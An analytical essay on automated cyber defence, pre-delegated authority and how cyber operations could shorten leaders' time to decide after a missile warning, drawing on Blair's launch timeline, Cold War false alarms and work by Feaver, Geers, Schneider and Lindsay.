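Some defensive actions are easier to reverse than others. A defender can lift a block almost at once. Reconnecting an isolated computer is also easy, but the work it would have done in the meantime is lost. A bad patch can crash a program, and restoring the old version may take hours. The harm also depends on what the computer does. If software wrongly isolates a machine that carries missile-warning data, operators can reconnect it, but they cannot recover the minutes they spent without its data. Automatic isolation would therefore need tighter limits in a nuclear warning centre than in an office.

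Actions outside the defender's own network are harder to reverse. An attack may come through a computer that also runs a hospital's systems, so shutting it down could hurt people who had nothing to do with the attack. Retaliation against a state is even harder to reverse. If a government hits the wrong country, an apology will not undo the damage, and that country may already have struck back.

### How far the nuclear precedent carries over

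When leaders expect a decision to leave no time to consult them, they can pre-delegate it, which means authorising subordinates or a system in advance to act under stated conditions. The United States did this with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, ask whether cyber commanders need similar authority.

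They identify three features of nuclear war that pushed policymakers towards pre-delegation. An attack could come quickly, it could come as a surprise, and the weapons were so specialised that only certain groups could be trained to use them. They argue that all three features have counterparts in cyber conflict.

Feaver and Geers think cyber-attacks may leave even less time to respond than nuclear attacks. A nuclear commander would probably have had enough warning to think before responding, whereas malicious code can do its damage before a cyber commander has collected any evidence. They therefore expect some automatic defence to be inevitable. But they also write that cyber operations typically move "at human speed", through many steps at which defenders can catch them. AI has made this less reassuring since 2017. The JadePuffer agent, for example, took 31 seconds to correct a failed login.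 An attack with many steps still gives defenders many chances to catch it, but some of those chances now pass too quickly for a human to act without automated defences.

Surprise makes it more useful to authorize defenders in advance, but it also makes the rules harder to write. The most advanced attacks use flaws that only the attacker knows about, so nobody can list beforehand every case in which a defender may act. Feaver and Geers conclude that cyber rules may have to be more permissive and flexible than the nuclear ones were. The drawback is that a loosely worded rule leaves more of the decision to the subordinate or the software.

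Specialisation matters because few political leaders understand networks well. Feaver and Geers worry that confusion about how hacking works could lead to worse decisions in a crisis. They suggest that leaders decide which outcomes they want well before a crisis, when they have time to ask questions, and leave the methods to specialists.

They find that cyber-attacks differ from nuclear war in two important ways: attribution (finding out who carried out an attack) and impact. "Ballistic missiles have a return address," they write, while most cyber investigations end at a hacked and abandoned computer. They also argue that cyber-attacks do not threaten a society's survival and that their effects are often temporary, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of giving authority away.

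The point about impact needs qualification. Lohn agrees that cyber-attacks have mostly been nuisances, but notes that one, NotPetya, caused billions of dollars in losses. He also warns that the record comes from a time of relative peace between the major cyber powers. Feaver and Geers were writing about cyber-attacks in general, but an attack that disabled nuclear command, or led a government to believe that missiles were coming, could have consequences on a nuclear scale.

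Even so, their main conclusion still holds, because it depends more on what defence requires than on how bad an attack might be. They think any pre-delegated cyber authority should be mostly defensive, and that defenders may not need more. A defender can block malicious code without knowing who sent it. In 2008, the US military found malicious code on classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command. It had arrived on a flash drive plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. Investigators suspected a foreign intelligence agency, perhaps Russia's, but could not be certain. The Pentagon responded anyway by banning flash drives worldwide.

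Speed is also a weaker reason to pre-delegate a counterattack than to pre-delegate a block, since Feaver and Geers expect that an aggressive counterattack would need a lot of human planning anyway. They make an exception for an attack that threatens irreparable harm and leaves no time to seek help from the country it came from. Commanders might then disable the attacking computer without knowing who controlled it, but Feaver and Geers would require firm attribution before any significant retaliation.

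The line between defence and attack may be hard to maintain. Feaver and Geers note that American nuclear pre-delegation spread beyond defensive weapons during the Cold War. They think this is even more likely with cyber weapons, because cyber weapons are less destructive.

### Fast moves and slow decisions

Lohn examines a contrast between fast tactics and slower operations and strategy that helps show which decisions can wait. Tactics are the individual moves, such as scanning a network or changing who has access to a file. Operations combine these moves into a campaign, and strategy concerns what a state wants from the campaign and what it is willing to risk.

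He expects AI to make little difference to tactical moves that are already fast. Large AI models are slow compared with ordinary software. AI helps more with tactics that used to be slow, such as finding flaws and writing patches. Attackers and defenders can both use this help, which explains much of the pressure to automate containment.

Operations and strategy are slower because people and institutions have to agree on what to do. After a serious attack, a government might have to weigh the evidence about who was responsible, the risk of escalation, the views of its allies and the value of keeping its own access to the attacker's networks secret. Lohn thinks that handing these decisions to machines would remove some of the delay but perhaps not all of it, even if the machines were better than people at making them. The people affected may have different, unstated preferences, and someone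 has to find out what those are. How fast a state acts at this level therefore depends largely on how brazen it is and how willing it is to delegate decisions to machines. Fear of a rival's delegation may change that willingness.

Attribution can take longer than everything else, with Lohn putting it at months or years. Investigators spent several years on Moonlight Maze, a campaign that stole American technical research and war-planning data. Feaver and Geers report that the investigators found few clues to its origin. Some cases go faster. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures less than four weeks after the attack came to light.

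AI could shorten or lengthen these investigations. It can search more data for clues, and Lohn points out that many clues would remain even if AI ran the whole attack, such as who owned the servers and who had a motive. But if Russian and Chinese attackers use the same model to write their code, the code will reveal less about which of them wrote it. An attacker could also tell an AI to imitate another group. A slow investigation would be much better than blaming the wrong country, which *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* warns could happen in a fast-moving crisis if governments rely too much on automated attribution.

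States have often waited before responding to cyber-attacks. Feaver and Geers write that Iran may have waited two years to retaliate for Stuxnet, before hitting the oil company Saudi Aramco, the Qatari gas company RasGas and several US banks. After the Sony attack, President Obama promised a proportional response "in a place and time and manner that we choose". Both governments could still respond after waiting. Lohn mentions that public anger may fade and legal action may become harder with delay, but these problems develop over months.

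### Whether a person at the "decide" step sets the ceiling

The Cipher Brief seems to contradict this. It divides a response into four steps (observe, orient, decide and act) and argues that AI can cut the time for the first two to almost nothing but cannot speed up a human decision. As long as a person decides, the whole cycle runs at human speed, and an adversary that removes the person can go through it many times faster.

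Whether that matters depends on the deadline. Suppose AI cuts detection and triage to almost nothing in the example above, and isolating the computer still takes five minutes. If the breakout takes 29 minutes, a person then has about 24 minutes to decide. Better tools have given the human more time, so the 20-minute approval that made the team lose before would now be quick enough. But if the breakout takes 27 seconds, The Cipher Brief is right that waiting for a person means losing.

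It also discusses whether the person in the loop is useful. Its example is a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems while "digital escorts" in the United States entered the changes for them. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering, so their presence slowed the work without making it safer. The same can happen when an analyst approves an AI's recommendation to isolate a computer but has no time to check it.

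People can stay in charge of containment without slowing it down if they decide in advance which computers software may isolate, what confidence level it must reach first, and who can reverse the action. This gives them time to think, and the software can then apply their decision in seconds. The approach works best for attacks of a kind someone has foreseen, so it will sometimes fail. The Cipher Brief makes a similar recommendation that if nobody can check a decision in time, an organisation should either narrow the system's scope or admit that it is autonomous and design controls to match.

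The Cipher Brief limits its argument to a class of decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive, and says people should keep making most others. How a state should respond to an attack falls outside that class. A defender who acts slowly loses more of the network as the intruder spreads, but a government can take a week to decide on sanctions, an indictment or a counterattack without the intruder gaining much, provided that technicians have already contained the attack. Retaliating within seconds would gain the government little, and it would be acting before it could know whom to blame.

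People therefore cannot respond quickly enough to contain the fastest intrusions, but this does not mean that leaders must decide on retaliation equally quickly. The exception would be an attack that threatened to destroy a state's ability to respond. A cyber-attack alone is unlikely to destroy a whole nuclear arsenal, but incoming missiles might destroy much of one, and the time to decide would then depend on how long they took to arrive.

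## How many minutes leaders have after a missile warning

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, but a president would have only a fraction of that time to think. The rest would go on detecting the attack, checking the warning, getting advisers on the line and carrying out an order. Bruce Blair, a US missile launch officer in the 1970s, later became a persistent critic of plans to launch quickly. His paper *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) estimates how long each step would take in a large Russian attack. The official procedures are secret, so these are one expert's estimates.

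### From detection to launch

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step | Duration in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the missiles' heat and alert warning centres | 1 |
| 1–4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America | 3 |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers | 5 |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | 1 |
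| 10–17 | The president deliberates | 7 |
| 17–18 | The president gives the order and proves their identity | 1 |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon writes and transmits the launch message | 2 |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the message and prepare their missiles | 2 |
| 22–27 | The silo missiles leave | 5 |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | – |

Satellites can detect a missile's heat only while its engines burn, for the first four to seven minutes. Warning crews have three minutes, which matches the limit that Johnson and Krabill cited. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, ten to fifteen minutes after launch, when the president is already weighing a response. Hays explains in *On the Precipice* (2026) that the system needs independent kinds of sensor so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Even so, he thinks a warning from the main infrared satellites alone might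 be enough to wake the president.

The emergency conference brings together the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They can advise, but only the president can order a launch. Blair notes that some advisers have failed to join in time, in both exercises and real events. Those who join just listen unless the president asks for their views.

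To give the order, the president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to carry out and confirms their identity with a code. The war room then sends the crews a message about half the length of a tweet. It contains the launch time, the chosen option, codes to unlock the weapons and codes to prove the message is genuine. Nobody can recall the silo missiles after launch.

### The decision-time budget

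To work out the decision time for silo missiles, the time for carrying out an order has to include getting them out of their silos, because a missile that is still there when a warhead lands is lost. In Blair's timeline, the first intercontinental missiles land after 27 minutes. Detection takes 1 minute, assessment 3, consultation (the conference call and the briefing) 6, and transmission and execution 10, which leaves:

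*27 − 1 − 3 − 6 − 10 = 7 minutes*

The president has ten minutes if the first warheads land after 30 minutes instead of 27. That is the upper limit The Japan Times (2017) attributes to Blair. Other estimates are mostly lower. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, gave three to seven minutes in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis allows two to three minutes at best. Blair gave a different range, 30 seconds to 12 minutes, in a talk summarised in Abolition Forum's *Risks Arising from Peacetime Nuclear Operations*, where he also quoted Ronald Reagan's complaint about having six minutes.

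These estimates depend partly on how certain a president wants to be. In Blair's timeline, the radars may not confirm the attack until minute 15, and the order has to go out at minute 17. A president who waited for the radars could have only two minutes left, about the same as Lewis's estimate.

A missile fired from a submarine closer in could arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. If every other step takes as long as before, the result is negative:

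*15 − 1 − 3 − 6 − 10 = −5 minutes*

The president would have no time to decide, and the last silo missiles would need another five minutes to get away. In practice, officers would hurry, and Blair said in his talk that the briefing might last only 30 seconds. The table shows what happens if some steps take more or less time.

| Change to the budget | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile |
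|---|---|---|
| None | 7 minutes | −5 minutes |
| Assessment takes three minutes longer | 4 minutes | −8 minutes |
| Conference call and briefing take 1.5 minutes instead of 6 | 11.5 minutes | −0.5 minutes |
| Transmission and execution take 7 minutes instead of 10 | 10 minutes | −2 minutes |
| Both of these savings together | 14.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The seven minutes for transmission and execution come from a 1975 report by the research organisation RAND, which estimated how long missiles in silos would take to reach high altitude after a president decided to launch them. The National Security Archive (2019), a private group that publishes declassified documents, includes that report in its history of quick-launch plans.

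Three extra minutes of checking would use up 43% of the president's seven minutes. Officials could save the most time by shortening consultation, but the president would then have less advice to consider in the extra time.

Submarine attacks leave leaders little time even if nobody makes a mistake. William Odom, a military aide in Jimmy Carter's White House, took a call from the Pentagon about a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon. The alarm was false, but the call made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

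### Why there is a deadline

These budgets assume that the president wants to fire the silo missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, explains why silo missiles create most of the time pressure. The United States can see an attack on them coming but cannot move them. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find. Bombers are more vulnerable, but with enough warning they can take off for somewhere safer without orders to attack.

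In Blair's timeline, US submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads are already landing, and bombers begin their attacks 8 to 12 hours after the launch. If these forces survive, a president can let the deadline for the silo missiles pass and still retaliate. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis put the launch process at two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, but the extra ten minutes matter little for a weapon the attacker cannot find.

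Chambers and colleagues think a president would feel strong pressure to launch quickly only during a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. A small attack would leave hundreds of silo missiles, the submarines and the bombers intact. They also stress that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons.

But a president can use surviving submarines only if orders can still reach them. Chambers and colleagues accept that a president who thought the command system was fragile might feel pressure to order a strike while it still worked. They want the United States to strengthen the system to prevent this. Blair was more worried, and described the system as acutely vulnerable in his article for the Arms Control Association. For cyber-attacks, this disagreement matters more than whether the president has six minutes or eight, because leaders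 would also face a deadline for using the submarines if an attack seemed about to cut the links to them.

The United States keeps the option of launching under attack mainly for deterrence, since an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to strike first. Harold Brown made a version of this argument in 1970 and later, as Carter's defense secretary, supported adding the option to the war plan. Odom objected in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would only hit "empty Soviet silos". His second point is weaker if the attacker has held some missiles back. Another critique from the Carter administration was that a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

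### How postures differ between countries

The United States can launch under attack, but according to Chambers and colleagues, several administrations have had a policy of not relying on that option. Under Reagan, a presidential directive added that Soviet planners should remain very uncertain about what the United States would do. Hays reports that the government still does not disclose whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first explosions, or wait until the attack was over.

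Russia appears to depend more on early warning. The National Security Archive reports that Soviet planners first doubted that their warning systems were good enough for a quick launch. A quick launch became more plausible by the early 1980s, as warning improved and the military hardened some missiles against nearby explosions. Remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia plans to strike back on warning. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, also lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. But Russia also has submarines and mobile missiles, so it could still retaliate if it waited.

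China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack before responding. More recently, Pentagon reports to Congress have described hundreds of new Chinese missile silos and a move towards launching on warning. Chambers and colleagues call China's forces quite survivable but note that scholars dispute this. If China comes to depend on its silos, its leaders may face the same deadline that American and Russian leaders already do.

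Britain keeps its own small nuclear arsenal on submarines rather than in silos. One submarine is always at sea, so an incoming missile does not force the prime minister to fire within minutes. The prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with the government. A prime minister can take days over these letters, but has to write them without knowing who will attack or why. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

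States with small arsenals can also have little warning of an attack. Hays warns that regional missiles can leave only minutes, which is a serious problem for neighbours such as India and Pakistan.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Warning centres regularly deal with missile launches, most of them harmless. In 1979 and 1980, American centres held 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year about possible missile launches. They judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023). Some of the most serious alarms came from the warning system itself, and none of those described here involved a cyber-attack.

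On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into the live warning displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on Harold Brown's explanation to the president's national security adviser. Brown wrote that officers at other command centres had noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and satellites had detected no launches. Officers concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

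Brown's account may be too reassuring. The National Security Archive describes records in which NORAD concluded, eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, that an attack was under way. If the records are right, the headquarters responsible for assessing the warning was still misjudging it when, by Brown's account, the matter had already been settled.

The next year, a computer chip that cost less than 50 cents caused several false alarms. NORAD's computers constantly sent other command centres a count of incoming missiles, which should have been zero. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and silo missiles, showed two incoming missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. About two minutes after the first false reading, the command ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the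 engines. A later display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Harold Brown told Carter that the duty officers had known from the start that the alarm was probably false, because the radars and satellites showed nothing. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's reconstruction, NORAD gave an all-clear after three minutes. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference 14 minutes into the incident and raised it to a higher level ten minutes later. Pacific Command then launched its airborne command post. The alert ended after 33 minutes, by which time real missiles would have landed.

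The fault came back on 6 June. This time NORAD issued a formal denial in three and a half minutes, but Strategic Air Command kept its crews on alert for 17 minutes. On both days, people recognised the false alarm much sooner than they stood down. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project blames checklists that gave staff no way to report that a display could not be trusted. The delay took no decision time from President Carter, because nobody had brought him into the conference, but it shows that an organisation can keep responding to a warning long after its staff have stopped believing it.

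Soviet officers had fewer ways to check a warning. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker that received satellite warnings of American launches. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that Soviet radars gave leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, and that the military had added the satellites that year to extend this to about 30. That night the system reported five missiles. Forden and colleagues think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana.

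Petrov decided in under five minutes that the alarm was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, although an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with just five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that he also distrusted the satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing. But real missiles would not have appeared on those radars until minutes later, so the lack of detections could not at first have confirmed that the alarm was false. Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022) reports that Petrov could relax only about 23 minutes later, when no missiles had hit.

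Petrov had no authority to launch anything. But if he had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors might have issued a preliminary command, which Chatham House describes as unlocking the command chain so it was ready for a launch order. The Soviet Union had given its leaders more time by adding a new sensor, but that sensor produced the false alarm, and the extra minutes were useful only if someone could tell whether the warning was real.

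In the American cases, people relied mainly on independent sensors, while Petrov had to rely more on his own judgement about what an attack would look like. Chambers and colleagues point out that people caught every false warning before it led to a presidential decision, and that the United States has added safeguards since. They worry more about a president misreading events during an actual war. But there have been only a few serious cases, and the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

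### Whether new weapons have shortened the budget

Hays lists hypersonic missiles among the weapons that could leave only minutes of warning. Hypersonic means faster than five times the speed of sound, but the warhead of an ordinary intercontinental missile travels at more than twenty times the speed of sound. A hypersonic glider gets its speed from a rocket and then flies through the upper atmosphere. Drag slows it down there, so over the same intercontinental distance it would not arrive much sooner than an ordinary warhead, and might arrive later.

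The glider does fly lower, so ground radars see it later. A radar cannot see past the horizon, and the distance at which an object rises above it is roughly:

*distance = √(2 × Earth's radius × height of the object)*

A warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres comes into a radar's view about 3,600 kilometres away, while a glider at 50 kilometres comes into view only about 800 kilometres away. If both travel at six kilometres a second, the radar gives ten minutes' warning of the warhead and just over two minutes' warning of the glider.

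Satellites can still detect the rocket that launches a hypersonic glider, so the first minute of Blair's timeline stays the same. A president willing to act on satellite data alone would lose little or no time, but one who insisted on radar confirmation would probably get it too late to use the silo missiles. Gliders therefore put more pressure on leaders to trust a single kind of sensor, even if the gliders take just as long to arrive.

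Other weapons can avoid the radars by taking a different route. In July and August 2021, China tested a system that sends a weapon partway around the Earth in orbit, which would let it approach the United States from the south. Hays notes that the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight. Leaders would then have no time to decide before the first explosion, though an attacker would need a great many of these missiles to destroy hundreds of silos.

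Warnings were also very short in the 1960s, when American radars gave three to seven minutes of warning of missiles from submarines near the coast and about 15 minutes for intercontinental missiles. In the early 1970s, infrared satellites raised the warning for intercontinental missiles to between 25 and 30 minutes. Leaders facing an intercontinental attack therefore have more warning today than in the 1960s, although new weapons may make that warning harder to confirm.

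## How a cyber operation uses up those minutes

A cyber operation can slow the handling of a missile warning in four ways. Warning data may disappear, operators may stop trusting the data they have, a link to a leader or a weapon may fail, or defenders may find an intruder without knowing what the intruder wants. There is no public record of a cyber-attack doing any of this during a real nuclear warning. In a 2026 *Texas National Security Review* interview, "The Balance of Control and Vulnerability", Schneider said nobody had seen a cyber-attack with nuclear effects, or a cyber threat that led a state to use nuclear weapons. Analysts therefore have to reason from how the systems work, from games and from accidents.

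### Four ways to lose time

If the data from warning satellites disappear, leaders learn of an attack later. If the first warning in Blair's timeline came from the radars, at minute 10 at the earliest, the time left to decide on the silo missiles would be:

*27 − 10 − 3 − 6 − 10 = −2 minutes*

With working satellites it would be seven minutes. Losing the satellites is close to the worst case, because the attacker would have to cut off several at once. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, lists duplicate sensors and sensors of different kinds among the defences. A smaller loss uses up less time, but staff still have to find out whether a screen is empty because nothing is happening or because something has broken. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* points out that an attacker who cut a data centre's power would gain only a short window, so the attack would mostly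 help someone who was ready to strike at once. Leaders on the defending side could work that out too, and might take a sudden blackout for the start of an attack.

Altered data can show false missiles or hide real ones. An attacker can also use up time without deceiving anyone, because operators who suspect tampering with a feed have to compare it with other feeds, call the site that runs it and perhaps restart it. Cimbala (2022), in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*, argues that this kind of doubt is worse in a crisis. Warning staff get used to how another country's forces normally behave and may misread unusual movements. With less time to decide, they are more likely to miss a real attack or see one that isn't there.

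A broken link can delay consultation if the president cannot reach an adviser, or transmission if a command post cannot reach the missile crews. How easily an attacker can break a link depends on its type. Schneider explains that an attacker usually has to be within a radio relay's line of sight to interfere with it, and that relays on aircraft keep moving. Satellite ground stations stay in one place, so they are easier to jam. Cables are the most secure because an attacker has to get to the cable itself, though this is easier under the sea than on a state's own territory. Staff can often switch to another route, but they first have to notice that a message has not arrived.

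Defenders may find an intruder in a nuclear network when there is no missile warning. They might have days to investigate and still not know whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. Even if the intruder only wanted to spy, staff who know about the intrusion have good reason to check the next missile warning more carefully. That extra checking can use up minutes needed for a decision, even if the warning comes days after the intrusion was discovered. Cimbala warns that a state which probes an opponent's command system too successfully may make a crisis harder for both sides to manage.

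### A ten-minute example

Suppose a president who wants to fire the silo missiles in time would have ten minutes to decide if everything worked, which is the upper end of Blair's estimate. One sensor feed then disagrees with the others, and staff spend four minutes rechecking it. After that, the link to Strategic Command fails, and they spend three minutes restoring it:

*10 − 4 − 3 = 3 minutes*

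The four and the three are invented, but they make it possible to compare different cases.

| What happens | Minutes lost | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recheck the feed, then restore the link | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 |
| A faulty chip and a damaged cable cause the same problems, with no attacker | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 |
| Two teams do the two jobs at the same time | 4 | 6 |
| Staff also have to recheck a second feed | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 | −1 |

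In all four cases, the president loses time because people are checking and repairing things. This is true no matter how quickly an intruder got in, and even if there was no intruder.

Speed can still help an attacker in two ways. First, an attacker with code already in place could break a link in the fifth minute of a missile warning, when a fault that is a routine repair on most days becomes very serious. Second, software could create doubt about several feeds at once, or break a second link as soon as staff had fixed the first. The AI agent that changed tactics 29 seconds after a healthcare organisation's defences blocked it was fast enough for this, but it was working on an ordinary network with a live connection. An attacker inside a nuclear warning centre would need a way to get information out as well as in, to see how the staff were reacting.

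### How the shape of a network changes the danger

Schneider thinks most writers on the subject pay too much attention to individual flaws and too little to how nuclear networks fit together. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors and command posts, and the links between them. Percolation theory studies how many nodes or links a network can lose before it stops working as a whole. The internet can survive a very large number of random losses because it has many small nodes and many routes between them. A network that sends everything through a few large hubs can fail after losing one or two of them.

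A simple calculation shows why extra routes help. If each route has a 20% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that three routes fail together is:

*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%*

But if all three routes depend on the same software, one flaw can stop them all, and the chance of losing all three goes back up towards 20%. Schneider therefore warns about weapons that share components or rely on a single navigation system.

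Governments still have good reasons to build hubs, which are cheaper and faster and make it easier to control who can give an order. A nuclear network in which hundreds of people could order a launch would be very hard to disable but much too dangerous to build.

Schneider relates these choices to three ways nuclear weapons could be used. Deliberate use is part of a state's strategy, for example to avoid losing a war. Inadvertent escalation happens when a conventional operation unintentionally leads the other side towards nuclear use. Accidental use happens without any state deciding to use the weapons, perhaps because a safety mechanism failed or someone misunderstood an order. Her table sorts networks by their shape and by whether they are entangled with conventional forces.

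| | A few large hubs with few routes | Many small nodes with many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

A nuclear network that is separate from conventional forces and has only a few hubs tempts an attacker to strike first, because the attacker knows what the hubs are for and can expect serious damage. If conventional forces also use the hubs, an attacker may hit the hubs for purely conventional reasons and alarm the other side. A network that both forces share and that has many small nodes is harder to disable, but it is so complicated that its own operators may not understand how a fault will spread.

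Schneider derives the hypotheses in the table from theory and has not measured how often each outcome occurs. A real system also doesn't fit neatly into one box. The American warning system now uses a large number of varied sensors, many of them shared with conventional forces, but combines their data in a few processing centres. The sensors belong in the right-hand column and the centres in the left.

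James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar whom Schneider quotes, makes the best-known argument about entanglement. He argues that in a conventional war between the United States and either China or Russia, both sides would have strong reasons to attack command and warning systems that also serve nuclear forces. For example, a satellite that watches for nuclear launches may also help track conventional missiles, so the side firing those missiles would want to disable it. After some weeks of war, the nuclear command systems of one or both countries could be badly damaged, even if neither had meant to threaten the other's nuclear weapons. Acton stresses that the danger includes Chinese or Russian attacks on American systems, which scholars have seldom considered since the Cold War.

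This danger comes mostly from misunderstanding, and it could build up over days or weeks of fighting. But a country that had already lost half its sensors would also have fewer ways to check whether a later missile warning was real.

Entanglement can also discourage attacks. Schneider notes that when there are many small nodes, each one is a less valuable target. Other scholars she cites think states may hold back from attacking networks on which their own civilians and forces depend. In the interview, Schneider said that scholars love the idea of inadvertent escalation but find it very hard to prove, and that there are very few examples of wars that began this way or by accident.

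### Why trust in data worries Schneider most

Schneider told the interviewers about her first job as a young US officer in South Korea in the early 2000s. She watched a screen that combined data from many sources and had to call a general if North Korea seemed to be attacking. When a mark on the screen began moving south, a more experienced colleague explained that only a few sensors were working at that time of day and that they tended to go wrong in known ways. She could therefore ignore that mark and keep trusting the rest of the data.

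She thinks that with today's far larger number of sensors, she would not know which one to doubt and would believe either everything or nothing. Either response would help an attacker. An officer who believes everything may accept a false missile track, while one who believes nothing has to start checking from the beginning with only minutes left.

Schneider ranks attacks on trust in data as the most dangerous partly for this reason and partly because they are more feasible than attacks on the sensors themselves or on command posts, which she considers the hardest targets. She expects attackers to get better at using radio signals to insert malicious code, which would help them reach systems that have no internet connection.

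Schneider's argument is weakest in the step from distrust to nuclear use. Operators who no longer believe their screens might panic, but they might also refuse to act on anything they see, and she concedes that it is very hard to predict which they would do. She also classes the result as accidental use, which by her own definition means that nobody decided to use the weapons. That fits a crew on high alert who misunderstand a garbled order, but not a president who sees false data and orders a strike, because the president has made a decision, though a mistaken one.

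In the article, she is most worried about confusion and accidents, but in the interview she said she had become increasingly convinced that the greater danger comes from attackers who feel certain they know where an opponent's network is weak. The two dangers can overlap, since false data may make someone confident and wrong. She suspects that AI makes such misplaced confidence more likely, because developers have built chatbots that make people feel sure of the answers, but she described that as an idea for her next paper.

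### Secrecy and the difficulty of getting in

Lindsay, a political scientist, writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command systems and secretly controlling them "cannot be overstated". The attackers would need to learn how the system works and rehearse the operation to convince their commanders that it would succeed. They would also need to know how the other side's staff behave, because people may find a way around a fault. Stuxnet took years, and Lindsay expects its target, an enrichment plant, to be easier to attack than the command system of a working nuclear force.

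States have nevertheless long been interested in such abilities. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme in which the United States planned to use electronic warfare and information operations against Soviet command of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage and were alarmed. He also cites reports that Israel used a cyber operation against Syrian air defences in 2007, and that the United States may have interfered with North Korean missile systems. These cases are good evidence that states want such abilities, but much weaker evidence that anyone could disable the nuclear command of a major power.

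Anyone who tried would face enormous danger if the operation failed or came to light. Lindsay therefore expects the attackers to be mainly other nuclear powers, which have their own weapons to fall back on. He thinks the most dangerous pairing is a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences facing a strong cyber power, and he rates the risk as high for North Korea facing the United States. In 2019 he rated the United States, Russia and China as moderate. Schneider gives another reason to worry about North Korea, whose 2022 nuclear law threatens pre-emptive nuclear use if its leaders judge that a devastating attack on important strategic targets is coming.

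Secrecy about cyber operations creates a danger even when leaders have time to think. To deter others with nuclear weapons, a state has to show that the weapons work, but it cannot reveal a secret way into an opponent's command system, because the opponent would close the gap. Suppose country A has secretly found a way to block most of country B's missiles. Each expects the other to back down, B because it thinks it can retaliate and A because it thinks B cannot. Both may stand firm, and more time would not correct B's mistake, because only A knows that the missiles can be blocked. A also has a reason to act early, since B could close the gap at any time, perhaps just by updating its software.

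Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. He considers an accidental launch unlikely and inadvertent escalation through entanglement possible, but he calls miscalculation caused by secrecy plausible without qualification. Even careful leaders could miscalculate if each side knew something the other did not. Most writers on the subject concentrate instead on confusion, which careful leaders might overcome.

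### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption is one obstacle between an attacker and a nuclear message. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They had already told the US government, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

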